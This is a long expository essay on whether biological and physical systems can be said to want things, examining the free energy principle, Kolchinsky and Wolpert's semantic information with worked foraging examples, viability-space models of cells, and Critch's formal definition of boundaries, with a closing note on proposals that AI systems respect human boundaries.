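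Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, suggest a way to apply this to hunger. Hunger is a signal that blood glucose may leave its usual range, and eating prevents that. An animal may be hungry for most of the day even though its glucose almost always stays within that range. If one calculates surprisal from glucose, eating is the preferred action.

This gives the right answer only because someone chose the right variable. The animal's record includes both its hours of hunger and its glucose levels. Physiologists choose glucose because they know the animal dies without it, and they can't learn that from the frequencies alone. The choice would be even harder for a species whose members were nearly all underfed, because their glucose might usually be too low as well.

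One could also reply by considering sequences of states. Hungry animals typically eat, so the sequence "hungry, then fed" has low surprisal, and the principle correctly predicts that the animal will eat. But an animal that alternates between the two states becomes hungry as often as it becomes fed. "Fed, then hungry" is therefore just as typical, and the statistics give no basis for calling one half of the cycle the goal and the other a nuisance.

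If the preferences do not come from the boundary's own statistics, evolution and learning are plausible sources. Animals that looked for food left more offspring, which helps to explain why living animals want food. But this explanation relies on the history of a lineage, and selection also favours wants that end an individual's life, such as the salmon's drive to spawn. Learned preferences can be just as bad for survival, as with a smoker's desire for cigarettes. Neither source makes wanting something equivalent to tending to persist.

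Lundh also doubts that preferences are beliefs. He finds it hard to credit a bacterium with beliefs about what is likely to happen, and argues that what a creature values cannot be reduced to what it expects. Supporters can answer the first point by treating "belief" as only a way of interpreting the cell's chemistry. The second is harder to answer, because a long-term prisoner fully expects to wake up in prison and still wants to get out. Most expectations change with the evidence, but an expectation that represents a want has to persist against the evidence and guide action instead. Even a firm expectation about the results of one's own actions need not be a want, since someone may be sure that skipping dinner will make them hungry without wanting to be hungry.

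### The dark room

According to the dark-room objection, a system that avoids surprisal should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. Yet animals play and explore. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a three-way conversation in which Thornton presses it as an information theorist, Friston answers, and Clark comments as a philosopher.

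Thornton imagines going to a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. He could remove the surprise by deciding that he is at an athletics meeting. How surprising a scene is therefore depends on how one interprets it. If agents can adopt any interpretation, the claim that they reduce surprise is true by definition. If they have no interpretation and only count how often each sensation occurs, the claim could be false, but it implies that they would go into the dark room.

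Friston replies that the objection confuses the entropy of the sensations, H(s), which is lowest in the dark room, with their average surprisal under the agent's model m, H(s|m). Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and each of ten daylight scenes a probability of 0.095. In the dark room the animal always has the same sensation, so the entropy is zero, but the surprisal is 3.0 nats at every moment. If it goes outside and sees the ten scenes equally often, the entropy rises to 2.3 nats but the average surprisal falls to 2.35 nats, so an animal with this model should leave the room.

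An animal with a different model should stay in the dark room, and Friston and colleagues give species that evolved to live in caves as an example. Friston admits that this answer is a tautology, because dark-room agents can exist only if they are able to exist. He says the tautology is deliberate and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms are here because they are fit and count as fit because they are here.

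Friston's reply defeats the original objection. Lundh, who reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently repeated the objection, thinks it fails for the reason Friston gave. But the reply makes the animal's behaviour depend on its model, and shows only that some model will make an animal leave the room, without establishing which model an animal has. *The Problems with Prediction* separates the dark room problem into several concerns, including whether such a general theory has any empirical content and whether it can specify which surroundings an organism should seek out instead of the room.

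Friston also says that an agent can compare models and select the best one. On its own, this would make the dark room more attractive, because an animal that stayed there could learn to expect darkness. To rule this out, some of its expectations, such as the expectation of food, must resist learning. Those expectations are its preferences, so the answer to the dark room problem relies on adding preferences, as does the answer about the hungry animal.

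Expected free energy gives the animal another reason to leave, or at least to turn on the light, because light makes its observations clearer and so resolves uncertainty. This makes good sense as an account of curiosity. But once the animal has fully examined an empty room, it has little left to learn there, and it needs some preference for being elsewhere in order to leave.

In the same conversation, Clark accepts that the principle may unify perception, learning and action, but worries that it is "a little bit too accommodating". The principle is compatible with very many ways of life, and most of what one wants to know about an animal lies in its particular expectations.

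### Does a rock want to be a rock?

If we can describe everything that persists as minimising free energy, and minimising free energy amounts to wanting, then a rock wants to stay in the states typical of rocks. Kathryn Nave makes a similar objection in her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), where she argues that the free energy principle reduces life to a kind of stability that pendulums also have. If a system's goal is just the state in which it usually ends up, then goals are "either everywhere, or nowhere at all". Supporters of the principle must either treat talk of goals as a convenient way of speaking or accept that everything that persists has goals.

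The fact that a system can be described as minimising free energy is not evidence that it wants anything. Physicists can derive a planet's orbit by requiring a quantity called the action to be stationary, but they can also derive it from forces, without mentioning any quantity to minimise or hold stationary. The first derivation is therefore no evidence that the planet wants a stationary action. If a passing star moved the planet into a new orbit, it would follow that orbit as readily as the old one, whereas a person who wants something out of reach will usually take it if the chance comes.

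If an animal's long-run behaviour defines its preferences, it also can't persistently fail to get what it prefers. The animal that is hungry 70% of the time counts as preferring to be hungry that often, however hard it looks for food. An animal that found even less food would count as having a stronger preference for hunger. Wants are different, because people and animals can want something for years without getting it.

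Persistence doesn't guarantee that a thing has goals. Living things can survive only in certain conditions, so they often notice changes in their surroundings and steer in response, but some things could persist without doing this. Bacteria living in perfectly uniform surroundings, for instance, might lose their sensors over many generations and still repair themselves. Old computer programs persist because people maintain them.

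Having a goal does not require a tendency to persist, either. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) mentions an argument that a heat-seeking missile has a purpose of its own, independent of its designers' conscious intentions. Whether or not that argument is right, the missile contains a state that directs its flight towards a target, and reaching the target destroys it.

### Having something at stake

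Nave's main example is the control centre that keeps Britain's power lines at 400 kilovolts. It monitors millions of sensors, uses demand forecasts, and can order a power station in Wales to release stored water before a surge. It also depends partly on its own success, because its backup generators would run out in a long blackout. But its wires and transistors would survive the blackout, and it could start again when the power returned. A bacterium that loses its energy supply cannot restart, because its enzymes and membrane fall apart.

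Nave concludes that only a system whose parts depend on its activity in this way has its own existence as a goal. She bases this on closure of constraints, the idea that a cell's parts maintain one another. This does distinguish bacteria from control centres, but less sharply than it seems to. Laboratories store living cells in liquid nitrogen, where their chemistry almost stops, and many start working again after thawing. One could answer that the freezer prevents their parts from decaying, but then cells differ from control centres in how quickly their parts decay under ordinary conditions.

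Her argument is also more about interests than about wants. The control centre has a set point that directs what it does, so it has a want in the thin sense that a thermostat does, but it seems that nothing can go well or badly *for it*. A rock has neither wants of this kind nor interests. Whether fragility is enough to give a bacterium an interest depends on whether needing something means being worse off without it. That step is disputed, and the accounts of self-maintenance also depend on it.

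Kiverstein and colleagues report a related criticism, published in 2022, by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer, who object that organisms change in open-ended ways as well as returning to their usual states, with examples such as the growth of embryos, metamorphosis and symbiosis. Nothing in a caterpillar's life so far makes having wings probable, so if its usual states were its preferred states, it ought to resist becoming a butterfly. One can include the butterfly in the preferences of the species by looking at the life cycle of earlier generations, but that would not help with a change that no ancestor had gone through.

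Kiverstein and colleagues think models based on the free energy principle could represent such histories if they described systems that move between temporary patterns and never settle in one. As far as they knew in 2022, nobody had yet built such models.

### Planning as the missing ingredient

Many supporters of the principle agree that rocks and pendulums have no goals in the sense that matters, and they look for a further feature that separates agents from these things. Beni and Friston choose planning. A cup of tea cooling towards room temperature can be described as minimising variational free energy, but its rate of cooling depends only on the present temperature difference. A person who adds cold milk to the tea is responding to what would happen if she didn't. She may also take a small sip first to find out how hot it is, accepting a slight risk of a burn. Beni and Friston say such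 agents have models with *temporal depth*, which cover the future results of possible actions. On this view, "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". They exclude evolution too, since natural selection works on the variants that exist now and doesn't compare possible futures.

Kiverstein and colleagues similarly distinguish *mere* active inference from *adaptive* active inference. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can come to swing in time, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion. This is mere active inference. In adaptive active inference, a system chooses among possible actions by their expected free energy. Their example is a simulated bacterium, built by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, which learned to swim towards food in this way.

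Planning is much better evidence of wanting than persistence is, because a system that compares futures needs something to compare them by. But the two papers differ on the most important test case. Kiverstein and colleagues treat swimming towards food as a model case of adaptive active inference, whereas Beni and Friston give a single cell as an example of something that may lack advanced agency. The disagreement may be partly about words, since Beni and Friston also allow for simpler kinds of goal-directedness. It may also reflect a difference between the simulation and the organism. The simulated bacterium is programmed to evaluate future actions, but a real *E. coli* could produce much the same movements by swimming on while the food concentration rises.

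Planning also has no special connection with maintaining a boundary, since a robot can plan a route without ever repairing itself. And a planner still needs preferences. Temporal depth explains how the tea drinker chooses between waiting and adding milk, but not why she would rather avoid a burnt tongue.

### A way of describing things

The other main defence is that the principle does apply to nearly everything, but that this is not a fault. In the 2012 conversation, Friston calls it "just a characterization of biological systems that exist", not a mechanism or a recipe for life. If the principle is a method of description, like weighing, then it is no objection that it applies to rocks as well as animals.

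This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it gives up the claim that the mathematics can be used to discover what something wants. Da Costa and colleagues say that any reward-seeking algorithm that meets their assumptions behaves the same as an active inference agent with some implicit set of predictions and preferences. So one can always find preferences that fit. Kiverstein and colleagues report that some writers accept this and treat the principle purely as a tool for predicting behaviour. They reject that view because they want models that truthfully represent what makes something an agent. Such models require evidence that the organism really contains a state that plays the role of the preferences in the model.

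Such evidence would have to come from changing the animal's circumstances. Suppose a researcher gives the hungry animal as much food as it can eat. If its preferences matched its record, it should skip enough meals to stay hungry 70% of the time. If it wants food, it should eat until it is full, and hunger should become rare. The result would rule out one of these two models of the animal, but not the free energy principle.

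## Can we measure what matters to a system by what keeps it going?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also study a system by changing its circumstances, but they look at whether it survives rather than what it chooses. In their theory, a researcher scrambles some of the information a system has about its surroundings and works out whether this makes the system less able to stay in existence. If it does, the scrambled information was *semantic information*, which the system needs in order to last. The system's other information may be accurate but makes no difference to its survival. The theory doesn't require a Markov blanket or a decision about which parts of the system are sensors and which are muscles.

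### Scrambling what a system knows

A researcher first chooses a system, an environment, a period of time τ, and a probability distribution over their starting states. The probabilities describe many similar cases, such as a population of birds in different forests. The researcher also needs a viability function, which scores how far the system still exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy,

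V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. V is zero if the system is certain to be in one particular state, and it falls as the system's state becomes less predictable.

They chose entropy partly because physicists know how it relates to heat and work, and partly because a system can't reliably stay within a small set of states unless its entropy is low. Their approximate bound, applied to the earlier estimate for *E. coli*, implies that a bacterium with a 90% chance of being alive must have an entropy at least 41 million bits below the maximum.

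The scrambling works as follows. Some birds hide food and remember where they put it, so the state of a bird's brain is correlated with the state of its forest. The researcher replaces the joint distribution p(x, y) with the product p(x)p(y), which leaves the brains and the forests as they were but pairs them at random. Each bird now has the memories of a bird from some other forest. The researcher follows the real and the scrambled populations to time τ and compares them. The difference,

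ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

is the *viability value* of the information.

Over a year, the birds with the wrong memories can't find their food and are more likely to die, so the value is high. If someone swaps rocks between fields, they crumble at much the same rate as before. The value is therefore low for rocks, and also for hurricanes, since moving them over equally warm sea makes little difference within an hour. (These three verdicts come from thought experiments, not from calculations.)

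The same test seems to exclude the thermostat. A thermostat with the wrong information about a room will make the room uncomfortable, but will usually last just as long. So the theory excludes the hurricane and the thermostat for the same reason, and both are awkward cases for other definitions of agency. The test wouldn't exclude every machine, since a controller that switches off its own chip before the chip overheats is using information to survive.

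These results depend on the period chosen. A well-fed bird would lose almost nothing by having the wrong memories for an hour. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a period between 100 milliseconds, about the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

### Finding the bits that matter

Scrambling all of a system's information shows whether that information matters, but not which part of it does. Suppose a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings. One bit identifies which of two places has food, and the other 1,000 have no effect on survival. To find the bit that matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble information partially. They sort the states of the environment into groups, and let the system keep its information about which group the actual state is in, but not about which state in that group it is.

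Each way of grouping preserves a certain amount of information and leads to a certain viability at time τ. The *information/viability curve* shows the best viability for each amount preserved. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of preserved information that keeps viability at its actual level. In the example, this is one bit.

They work this out for a simulated agent that looks for food. Its world is a row of five locations, and the food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle with a "target" that correctly represents where the food is. It moves towards its target and eats as soon as it is within one location of the food. If it goes five steps without eating, it dies. Since the agent starts out knowing which of the five locations has the food, it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information.

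Food at location 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach when the agent starts, so the agent eats it at once whatever its target is. One can therefore let the agent confuse these three locations at no cost. Its target makes a difference only when the food is at one of the ends. Keeping the ends separate and grouping the middle three preserves

2 × 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) = 0.93 + 0.44 = 1.37 bits,

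which is the agent's semantic information. Under this grouping, a target of 2 indicates only that the food is at 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this the *semantic content* of the agent's state. *Semantic efficiency* is the share of the information that matters, here 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

The reported viability value is about 22.1 bits. After full scrambling, the agent heads for a random location. It starves if the food is at one end and its target is in the middle or on the far side, which happens in 6 of the 25 equally likely combinations, or 24%. The model gives the dead state an entropy of 100 bits because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. Starvation alone should therefore lower viability by about 24 bits, close to the reported figure. If the modellers had chosen 200 bits for death, the viability value would have been about twice as large,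 but the semantic information would still have been 1.37 bits.

Dividing the value by the amount of information gives the *thermodynamic multiplier*, here 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. Under Landauer's bound, the minimum work needed to acquire one bit could instead have lowered the system's entropy by one bit, so a multiplier above 1 means that the information is worth more than the minimum work needed to acquire it.

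The multiplier, the ratio of the energy a system gains from information to the energy needed to acquire it, can be enormous. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and the system has time to visit only one. The single bit that identifies the right place adds half a million joules to the system's average gain, and acquiring that bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The actual energy requirement may be much higher, and something other than the system may supply it.

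Information can also have negative value. In a second version of the model, the agent would do better without information about its target, because it uses that information to move away, like a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims in the opposite direction.

| | Moves towards food | Moves away from food |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the start | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
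| Semantic efficiency | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Viability value | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |
| Thermodynamic multiplier | 9.5 | −5.9 |

The amount of semantic information is the same for both agents, because every bit that affects survival counts, whether it helps or harms. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard the negative values as a strength of the theory, since philosophers have long held that anything meaningful must be able to mislead.

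Both agents have all their information at the start, so their semantic information is *stored*. The theory has a second version, *observed* semantic information, for systems that keep collecting new information, such as a bacterium swimming towards food. It uses *transfer entropy*, which measures how much the environment's present state reduces uncertainty about the system's next state when one already knows the system's present state. The researcher leaves the starting states unchanged and scrambles the system's response to its surroundings at each step. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies this version to a bacterium that follows chemical gradients.

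One can also measure information flowing from a system to its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention people with diabetes who wear an "artificial pancreas", a device that measures their blood sugar and supplies insulin. The information that the device has about its wearer helps keep them alive. As with the kitten warmed by its mother, the information keeping a system alive may be held by something else.

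### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to a less artificial model in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. They knew of only one earlier application, a short study of synthetic cells. Their forager crosses a plain in a straight line at constant speed, burning fuel as it goes. It turns towards food that comes within its detection radius R and picks up any food within a smaller radius r. They define its viability as its expected lifetime.

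They then made the sensor less accurate, so that the forager's initial heading could be wrong by up to some maximum angle. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. If the errors are spread evenly over a fraction η of the full circle, each detection supplies log₂(1/η) bits. The forager's lifetime hardly changed as the first bits were lost, and then fell steeply.

This plateau occurs because a forager that is slightly off course still passes close enough to the food to pick it up. It starts to miss only when its error can exceed the angle whose sine is r/R. In Sowinski and colleagues' main simulations, R was four times r, so the angle is 14.5° and η is 0.080, or about 3.6 bits per detection. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or metabolic rate, and they found the same threshold with three more complicated ways of searching.

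The plateau is not completely flat, however. With r as the unit of distance, a forager that detects food 4 units away travels 3 units to reach it if it heads straight there, but 3.87 if it is off by the full 14.5°. Even small errors therefore waste a little fuel. Under the original definition, which requires viability to stay exactly the same, almost any loss of accuracy would count as a loss of semantic information. Because direction is a continuous quantity, a perfect sensor supplies infinitely many bits, so the semantic information would be infinite too. Sowinski and colleagues sensibly ignore the small losses, but the amount of information that "matters" then depends partly on how large a loss one is willing to ignore.

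The evidence so far comes mainly from models. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a proposed experiment in a flow reactor. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies parts of the theory to a model of a living planet, but omits the scrambling and measures only the correlations between life and its environment. This is easier, but correlations alone don't show which information the living things need.

### When a system has several needs

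A single viability score doesn't show which of a system's needs is in danger. McShaffrey and Beer's *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) sets the limits within which a modelled organism counts as alive, then calculates the borders between starting states that eventually lead to survival and those that lead to each kind of death. The paper doesn't calculate semantic information, but its maps show which kind of death, if any, follows from each starting state, and a single score would leave that out.

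Their simplest cell needs two molecules, M₁ and M₂. It makes each from a different food, and each speeds up the production of the other. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, and it bursts if the two together exceed 20. These three limits allow six ways to die, counting those in which the cell breaks two limits at once, and four of them occur. The cell can survive indefinitely if the concentrations settle at about 13.8 and 4.7, which total 18.5, close to the bursting point.

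Whether more of one molecule helps the cell depends on how much of the other it has. Under the paper's equations, a cell that starts with 10 of M₁ and 9.9 of M₂ makes molecules faster than it loses them and soon bursts. A cell that starts with 16 and 3.9 has the same total, but it loses molecules faster than it makes them and settles safely. The cell can't live without M₂, but we can't conclude that more M₂ would be good for it without knowing its state.

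McShaffrey and Beer next let the cell move along a line with a different food more plentiful at each end. It heads for the food that supplies whichever molecule it has less of. If it starts badly short of both, a tiny change in the starting amounts can change which one runs out first. Its movement depends only on the balance between the molecules, not their total, so it keeps heading towards food even when it is about to burst. Its behaviour therefore responds to its need for each molecule but not to its need to avoid bursting.

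In the last model, two cells affect each other's chemistry. The first cell needs the second to survive. Alone, it always dies because its molecule either runs out or builds up until the cell bursts, but from some starting states both cells survive together. The second cell can also survive alone.

### Who chooses the viability function?

Researchers disagree about whether viability is defined by the system itself or by the person studying it. Sowinski and colleagues call it "endogenously defined", and *The Physics of Life* treats it as a product of the system's own dynamics. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, and they seem to be right. The dynamics determine the function's value once someone has chosen it, but not which function to choose. The studies above use different criteria: negative entropy, expected lifetime, and limits on chemical concentrations.

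The choice of measure can change the result. An insect preserved in amber has low entropy, so its viability is high when measured by negative entropy but zero when measured by remaining lifetime. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that a system can have low entropy without being in a state in which it can maintain itself. They also note that low entropy doesn't preserve identity, since humans and rhinoceroses both have it. A process that reliably turned people into rhinoceroses therefore need not reduce their viability as measured by negative entropy.

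One could instead use the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself, but someone would have to list those states. The list takes a few lines for a modelled cell but is extremely hard to write for a real bacterium.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend their approach by comparing viability with utility. A utility function usually suits only one kind of situation, but viability can apply to a rock, a person or a galaxy. A system also needs to stay in existence to achieve almost any other goal over time. They suggest that researchers might eventually derive the right viability function from the states towards which the system and its environment tend. Doing so would answer much of the objection. But a hurricane also tends towards certain states, so the derivation wouldn't by itself show that staying in them matters *to* the system.

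### When survival and wants part

The forager example is a first reason to doubt that needing information to survive amounts to wanting something. A forager that moves fast enough finds more food than it burns and lives almost indefinitely, even if its sensor is completely random. With a working sensor, it still turns towards every piece of food it detects, as it did when food was scarce. The same internal state directs the same behaviour, but the information no longer affects survival. If that state was a want when food was scarce, it is still one now, even though the semantic information is gone.

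The food-avoiding agent raises a different problem. In the thin sense in which a thermostat wants 20°C, this agent wants to get away from food, which it needs. The measure correctly shows that its information harms it, and one may fairly call its behaviour a malfunction. It is harder to call it a malfunction when a bird dies luring a predator away from her nest, because her senses worked and she did what she was trying to do. Yet her information about the predator and the nest also has a negative viability value, because it shortened her life.

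A Pacific salmon finds its home river partly by smell, spawns there and dies. If salmon that couldn't find the river would live longer at sea, scrambling the information they get from smell would raise their viability. By this measure the salmon's navigation would be a mistake, like the mutant bacterium's behaviour, even though the whole migration depends on it.

An evolutionary account of meaning explains the salmon's behaviour better. It holds that a small black spot in a frog's field of view means "fly" because frogs that snapped at such spots left more offspring. The smell of the river would mean a place to spawn for the same reason. Kolchinsky and Wolpert set this approach aside because it depends on a system's past and can't apply to things that natural selection hasn't shaped, such as the first protocells or an organism designed from scratch. Their own account is more general as a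 result, but it doesn't explain behaviour that serves reproduction at the cost of survival as well.

One could keep the theory but measure the viability of the salmon's lineage instead of the individual fish. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, proposes a more general measure of semantic information that doesn't centre on survival, and mentions viral molecules whose information secured the viability of many later generations. Measuring the lineage would make the smell of the river valuable, but it would show what the lineage needs. The fish that swims upstream would still be following a want of its own that ends its life.

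Survival has a better claim to be an *interest*. People call a parent's death for her children a sacrifice because they think she gave up something that was good for her, even if she wanted to do it. Survival is useful for most of what people care about, but it can't be their only interest. Someone may love a concert even if knowing where and when it took place made no difference to how long they lived. The theory would class that information with the 1,000 bits that don't matter. Survival also isn't always good for people, since a patient in unbearable pain may have good reason to refuse a treatment that would keep them alive.

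### Searching for agents

The theory could also be used to find agents without specifying beforehand which systems they are. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that the more semantic information a physical system has, or the higher it scores on a related measure, the more it qualifies as an agent. One could then search across divisions of the world into system and environment, timescales, and starting distributions for the combinations with the highest scores.

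They left this search, including the choice of measure, to future work. The later studies described here don't carry it out either. Sowinski and colleagues, for example, decide in advance which part of their model is the forager, although they suggest that the threshold at the end of the plateau may help explain how agents arise.

Even a small search would be laborious. A world with 30 variables can be divided into system and environment in more than a billion ways. For each division, the researcher also has to try different groupings of the environment's states. There are 52 ways to group five states and about 50 trillion ways to group 20. A practical search would have to rely on shortcuts.

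The choice of measure may be a deeper problem. If one maximises semantic information, an agent that flees from food scores as highly as one that finds it. This would be acceptable if agents can be bad at surviving, but it fits poorly with the idea that an agent is something that maintains itself.

Maximising the viability value excludes the food-avoider but favours size. If two birds live in separate forests and have no effect on each other, their entropies add up, so the information of the pair, treated as a single system, has exactly twice the value of each bird's information. A search for the highest value would therefore rank the pair above either bird, and a thousand unconnected birds above the pair. The thermodynamic multiplier removes this advantage, because the pair also has twice as much information. But the pair and the single bird then get the same score, so the multiplier can't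 single out the individual bird. Closure of constraints could, since the parts of one bird maintain each other and the two birds do not.

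## Can information flow and decisions define the boundary instead?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the scientist choose what counts as a system's continued existence. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tries to build the answer into his definition of a living system. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he requires a boundary that roughly separates the system's inside from its outside. The boundary and the inside must also make decisions together that maintain both this separation and the decision-making itself. Because the definition specifies what has to last, nobody has to choose a separate measure of survival. Critch avoids the word "agent" because he thinks living systems are often not very agentic.

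### Inward and outward leaks

Critch divides the complete state of the world into four parts. The *viscera*, V, are the inside of the system, and the *environment*, E, is everything outside it. The boundary between them has two parts. The *passive boundary*, P, consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, such as a cell's receptors, and the *active boundary*, A, of those that the viscera mainly control, such as the cell's pumps. The four parts must account for everything exactly once but need not be separate regions of space.

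Time moves in steps, and the state of the world at one step determines the probabilities for the next. Ideally, the environment affects the viscera and the active boundary only by way of the passive boundary, and the viscera affect the outside only by way of the active boundary. Critch measures departures from this ideal with two quantities:

Infiltration = Agg I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

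Exfiltration = Agg I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t).

I(X; Y | Z) is the *conditional mutual information*, or how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the values for all the steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state already provides. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction.

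If both quantities are small, Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". This test is easier for simple organisms to pass than the one Friston's critics applied. The one-way sensor failed their test because its internal state lags behind its readings, but Critch treats the present internal state as already known. If the time steps are short enough, the environment then adds nothing to the prediction, and the sensor has a perfect boundary.

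### A cell that leaks one bit

Suppose that a toxin is present outside a cell with probability 1/2 at each step, whatever happened before. A receptor registers the toxin one step later, the cell's internal chemistry copies the receptor, and a pump copies the chemistry:

P_{t+1} = E_t, V_{t+1} = P_t, A_{t+1} = V_t.

Information about the toxin keeps entering this cell, yet infiltration is zero because the chemistry's next state can be predicted from the receptor's present state. Now suppose the membrane has a hole, and a second internal chemical, L, responds directly to the toxin, so that L_{t+1} = E_t. From the cell's present state alone, we can only guess the next value of L. Knowing whether the toxin is outside makes the prediction certain, so infiltration is now one bit per step.

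Critch connects this to decisions through what he calls a *decision rule*, which is any function that takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. It describes the system as choosing its next move based on its own state and its perceptions. The environment is not an input, so if a rule gives exactly the right probabilities at every step, those probabilities cannot depend on the environment once V, A and P are known, and infiltration must be zero.

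In the leaking cell, however, the best possible rule gives each value of L a probability of 1/2, even though the toxin has already determined which value will follow. One error measure Critch suggests is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's, which here is log₂(1/0.5), or one bit. On this measure, the smallest error any rule can achieve at a given step always equals the infiltration at that step.

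However, the number of bits is a poor measure of the damage. If the toxin is present 99% of the time, infiltration through the same hole drops to 0.08 bits per step, and if it is always present, infiltration is zero, even though the cell absorbs more toxin than before. The result also depends on the choice of Agg, because a puncture that leaks one bit once in a thousand steps adds only 0.001 bits to the average but raises the maximum to one bit.

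The length of the steps can also change the result. Suppose someone observes the intact cell only at every second step. The toxin affects the receptor and then the chemistry between two observations, so the chemistry can now be predicted from the environment but not from the cell's last observed state. The formula gives an infiltration of one bit, even though the cell has no hole. In this example, the length of the steps determines whether the cell has a boundary, although Critch thinks a setting for it isn't crucial and could come later.

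Scott Garrabrant, whose mathematical work on agents Critch builds on, liked the proposal very much but objected that it treats time as a single line of moments along which a system persists. He also doubted that every boundary splits neatly into active and passive parts. Skin temperature, for instance, depends on both blood flow and the weather. Critch replied that one could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to assign each feature to the side with more control over it. This always gives an answer, but Garrabrant found it too approximate.

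### Does the definition pick out agents?

The last part of Critch's definition requires the decisions to perpetuate the system. He formalizes this by calling a decision rule a *good fit* for a period if its total error over the period is small. The error stays small only if infiltration stays low and the system does nothing that badly damages the rule's later accuracy. A matching rule for the environment requires the surroundings to be hospitable enough.

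A rock seems to pass this test. The rule that it keeps its structure and warms up when its surface does will predict its behavior well for a very long time, and nothing the rock does will undermine the rule. An ordinary thermostat probably passes too, since switching on the heating doesn't break it. Both seem to pass because the mathematics counts any function with the right inputs and outputs as a decision rule, and a system can perpetuate its rule just by not disrupting it. Critch's verbal description, that the system "takes actions that continue its own survival", would exclude both.

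One could repair this by requiring that the rule would soon fail if the system acted differently. A bacterium that stopped rebuilding its membrane would soon lose its boundary, whereas the thermostat would stay intact through a winter of inactivity. This requirement brings the definition close to the self-maintenance accounts, and the definition would then separate bacteria from rocks mainly because of it.

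The definition also gives little information about what a system wants. Critch stresses that a rule's error measures how badly the rule predicts the system, not how badly the system chooses. A rule may include a utility function, but it may equally be a list of reflexes.

### Three reasons not to assume free energy minimisation

Critch's division of the world is nearly identical to the one in Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook on active inference, which he noticed after his second draft. But he thinks the textbook's assumption that living systems minimise free energy is a crucial mistake, and he gives three reasons.

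First, many organisms are better described as *satisficers*, which settle for something good enough, than as optimisers. This is plausible as biology but weakens the theory only a little, because a modeller can give every acceptable level of blood sugar the same high probability. Surprisal is then equally low across the range, so an animal that minimises it has no reason to seek a better level once its blood sugar is within the range.

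His second reason is that a theory of energy minimisation overlooks how organisms can bargain with one another to save energy for other goals. Trees in a forest, for example, would all save wood if they could agree to stay short. But the trees would be saving physical energy, which variational free energy is not. The objection is stronger against the idea that everything an organism does serves its persistence, since organisms with energy to spare may use it for something else.

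Critch's third reason is stronger. He thinks real organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves going as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise relative to their models of the world. This view avoids treating an animal's usual condition as the one it prefers. An animal that is hungry 70% of the time can follow the same rule, "look for food when hungry", before and after a researcher gives it unlimited food.

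Critch supports his view by remarking that systems which decide to perpetuate themselves last longer and so become more common. The Pacific salmon is still a problem, because it is common even though following its rule kills it.

### A preference that outsiders can check

Critch wants theories of cooperation to use boundaries in some of the places where they usually use preferences. People's preferences differ and are hard for outsiders to verify, but very different observers could in principle agree on whether a boundary is intact, because that depends on information and causation. He suspects that separate parties would therefore arrive at respect for boundaries as a norm without discussing it first. He labels this part speculation, although he thinks there is a theorem to be found.

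A norm that is easy to check is easier to agree on, but that doesn't settle whose boundaries it should cover, since tumours and bacteria may have boundaries too. Checking would also be hard in practice, because the formulas require the probabilities of complete states of the world.

A norm against all boundary crossings would also forbid much of ordinary life. In Critch's example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their boundaries to exchange DNA, so material crosses directly from one into the other. But Critch says that Alex has not *violated* Bailey's boundary if Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and is what leads Bailey to open up.

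Viruses make this harder to apply. A comment on Chris Lakin's 2024 post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* points out that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane; the cell lets them in, much as it takes in nutrients. The comment asks how to distinguish the two cases without mentioning preferences. Critch's definition suggests that the difference is whether the cell's decision rule keeps working afterward, as it does when the cell takes in nutrients but not when a virus takes over. This seems right for cells, but it means that whether a crossing counts as a violation depends on what happens afterward as well as on whether the cell opened up.

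### Protecting boundaries instead of inferring values

Lakin and David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as "davidad", want AI systems to respect boundaries so that nobody has to work out everyone's values first. As Lakin puts it, one can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing what it prefers. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human being's Markov blanket. Taken literally, this definition drops Critch's distinction, because it counts every leak as a violation.

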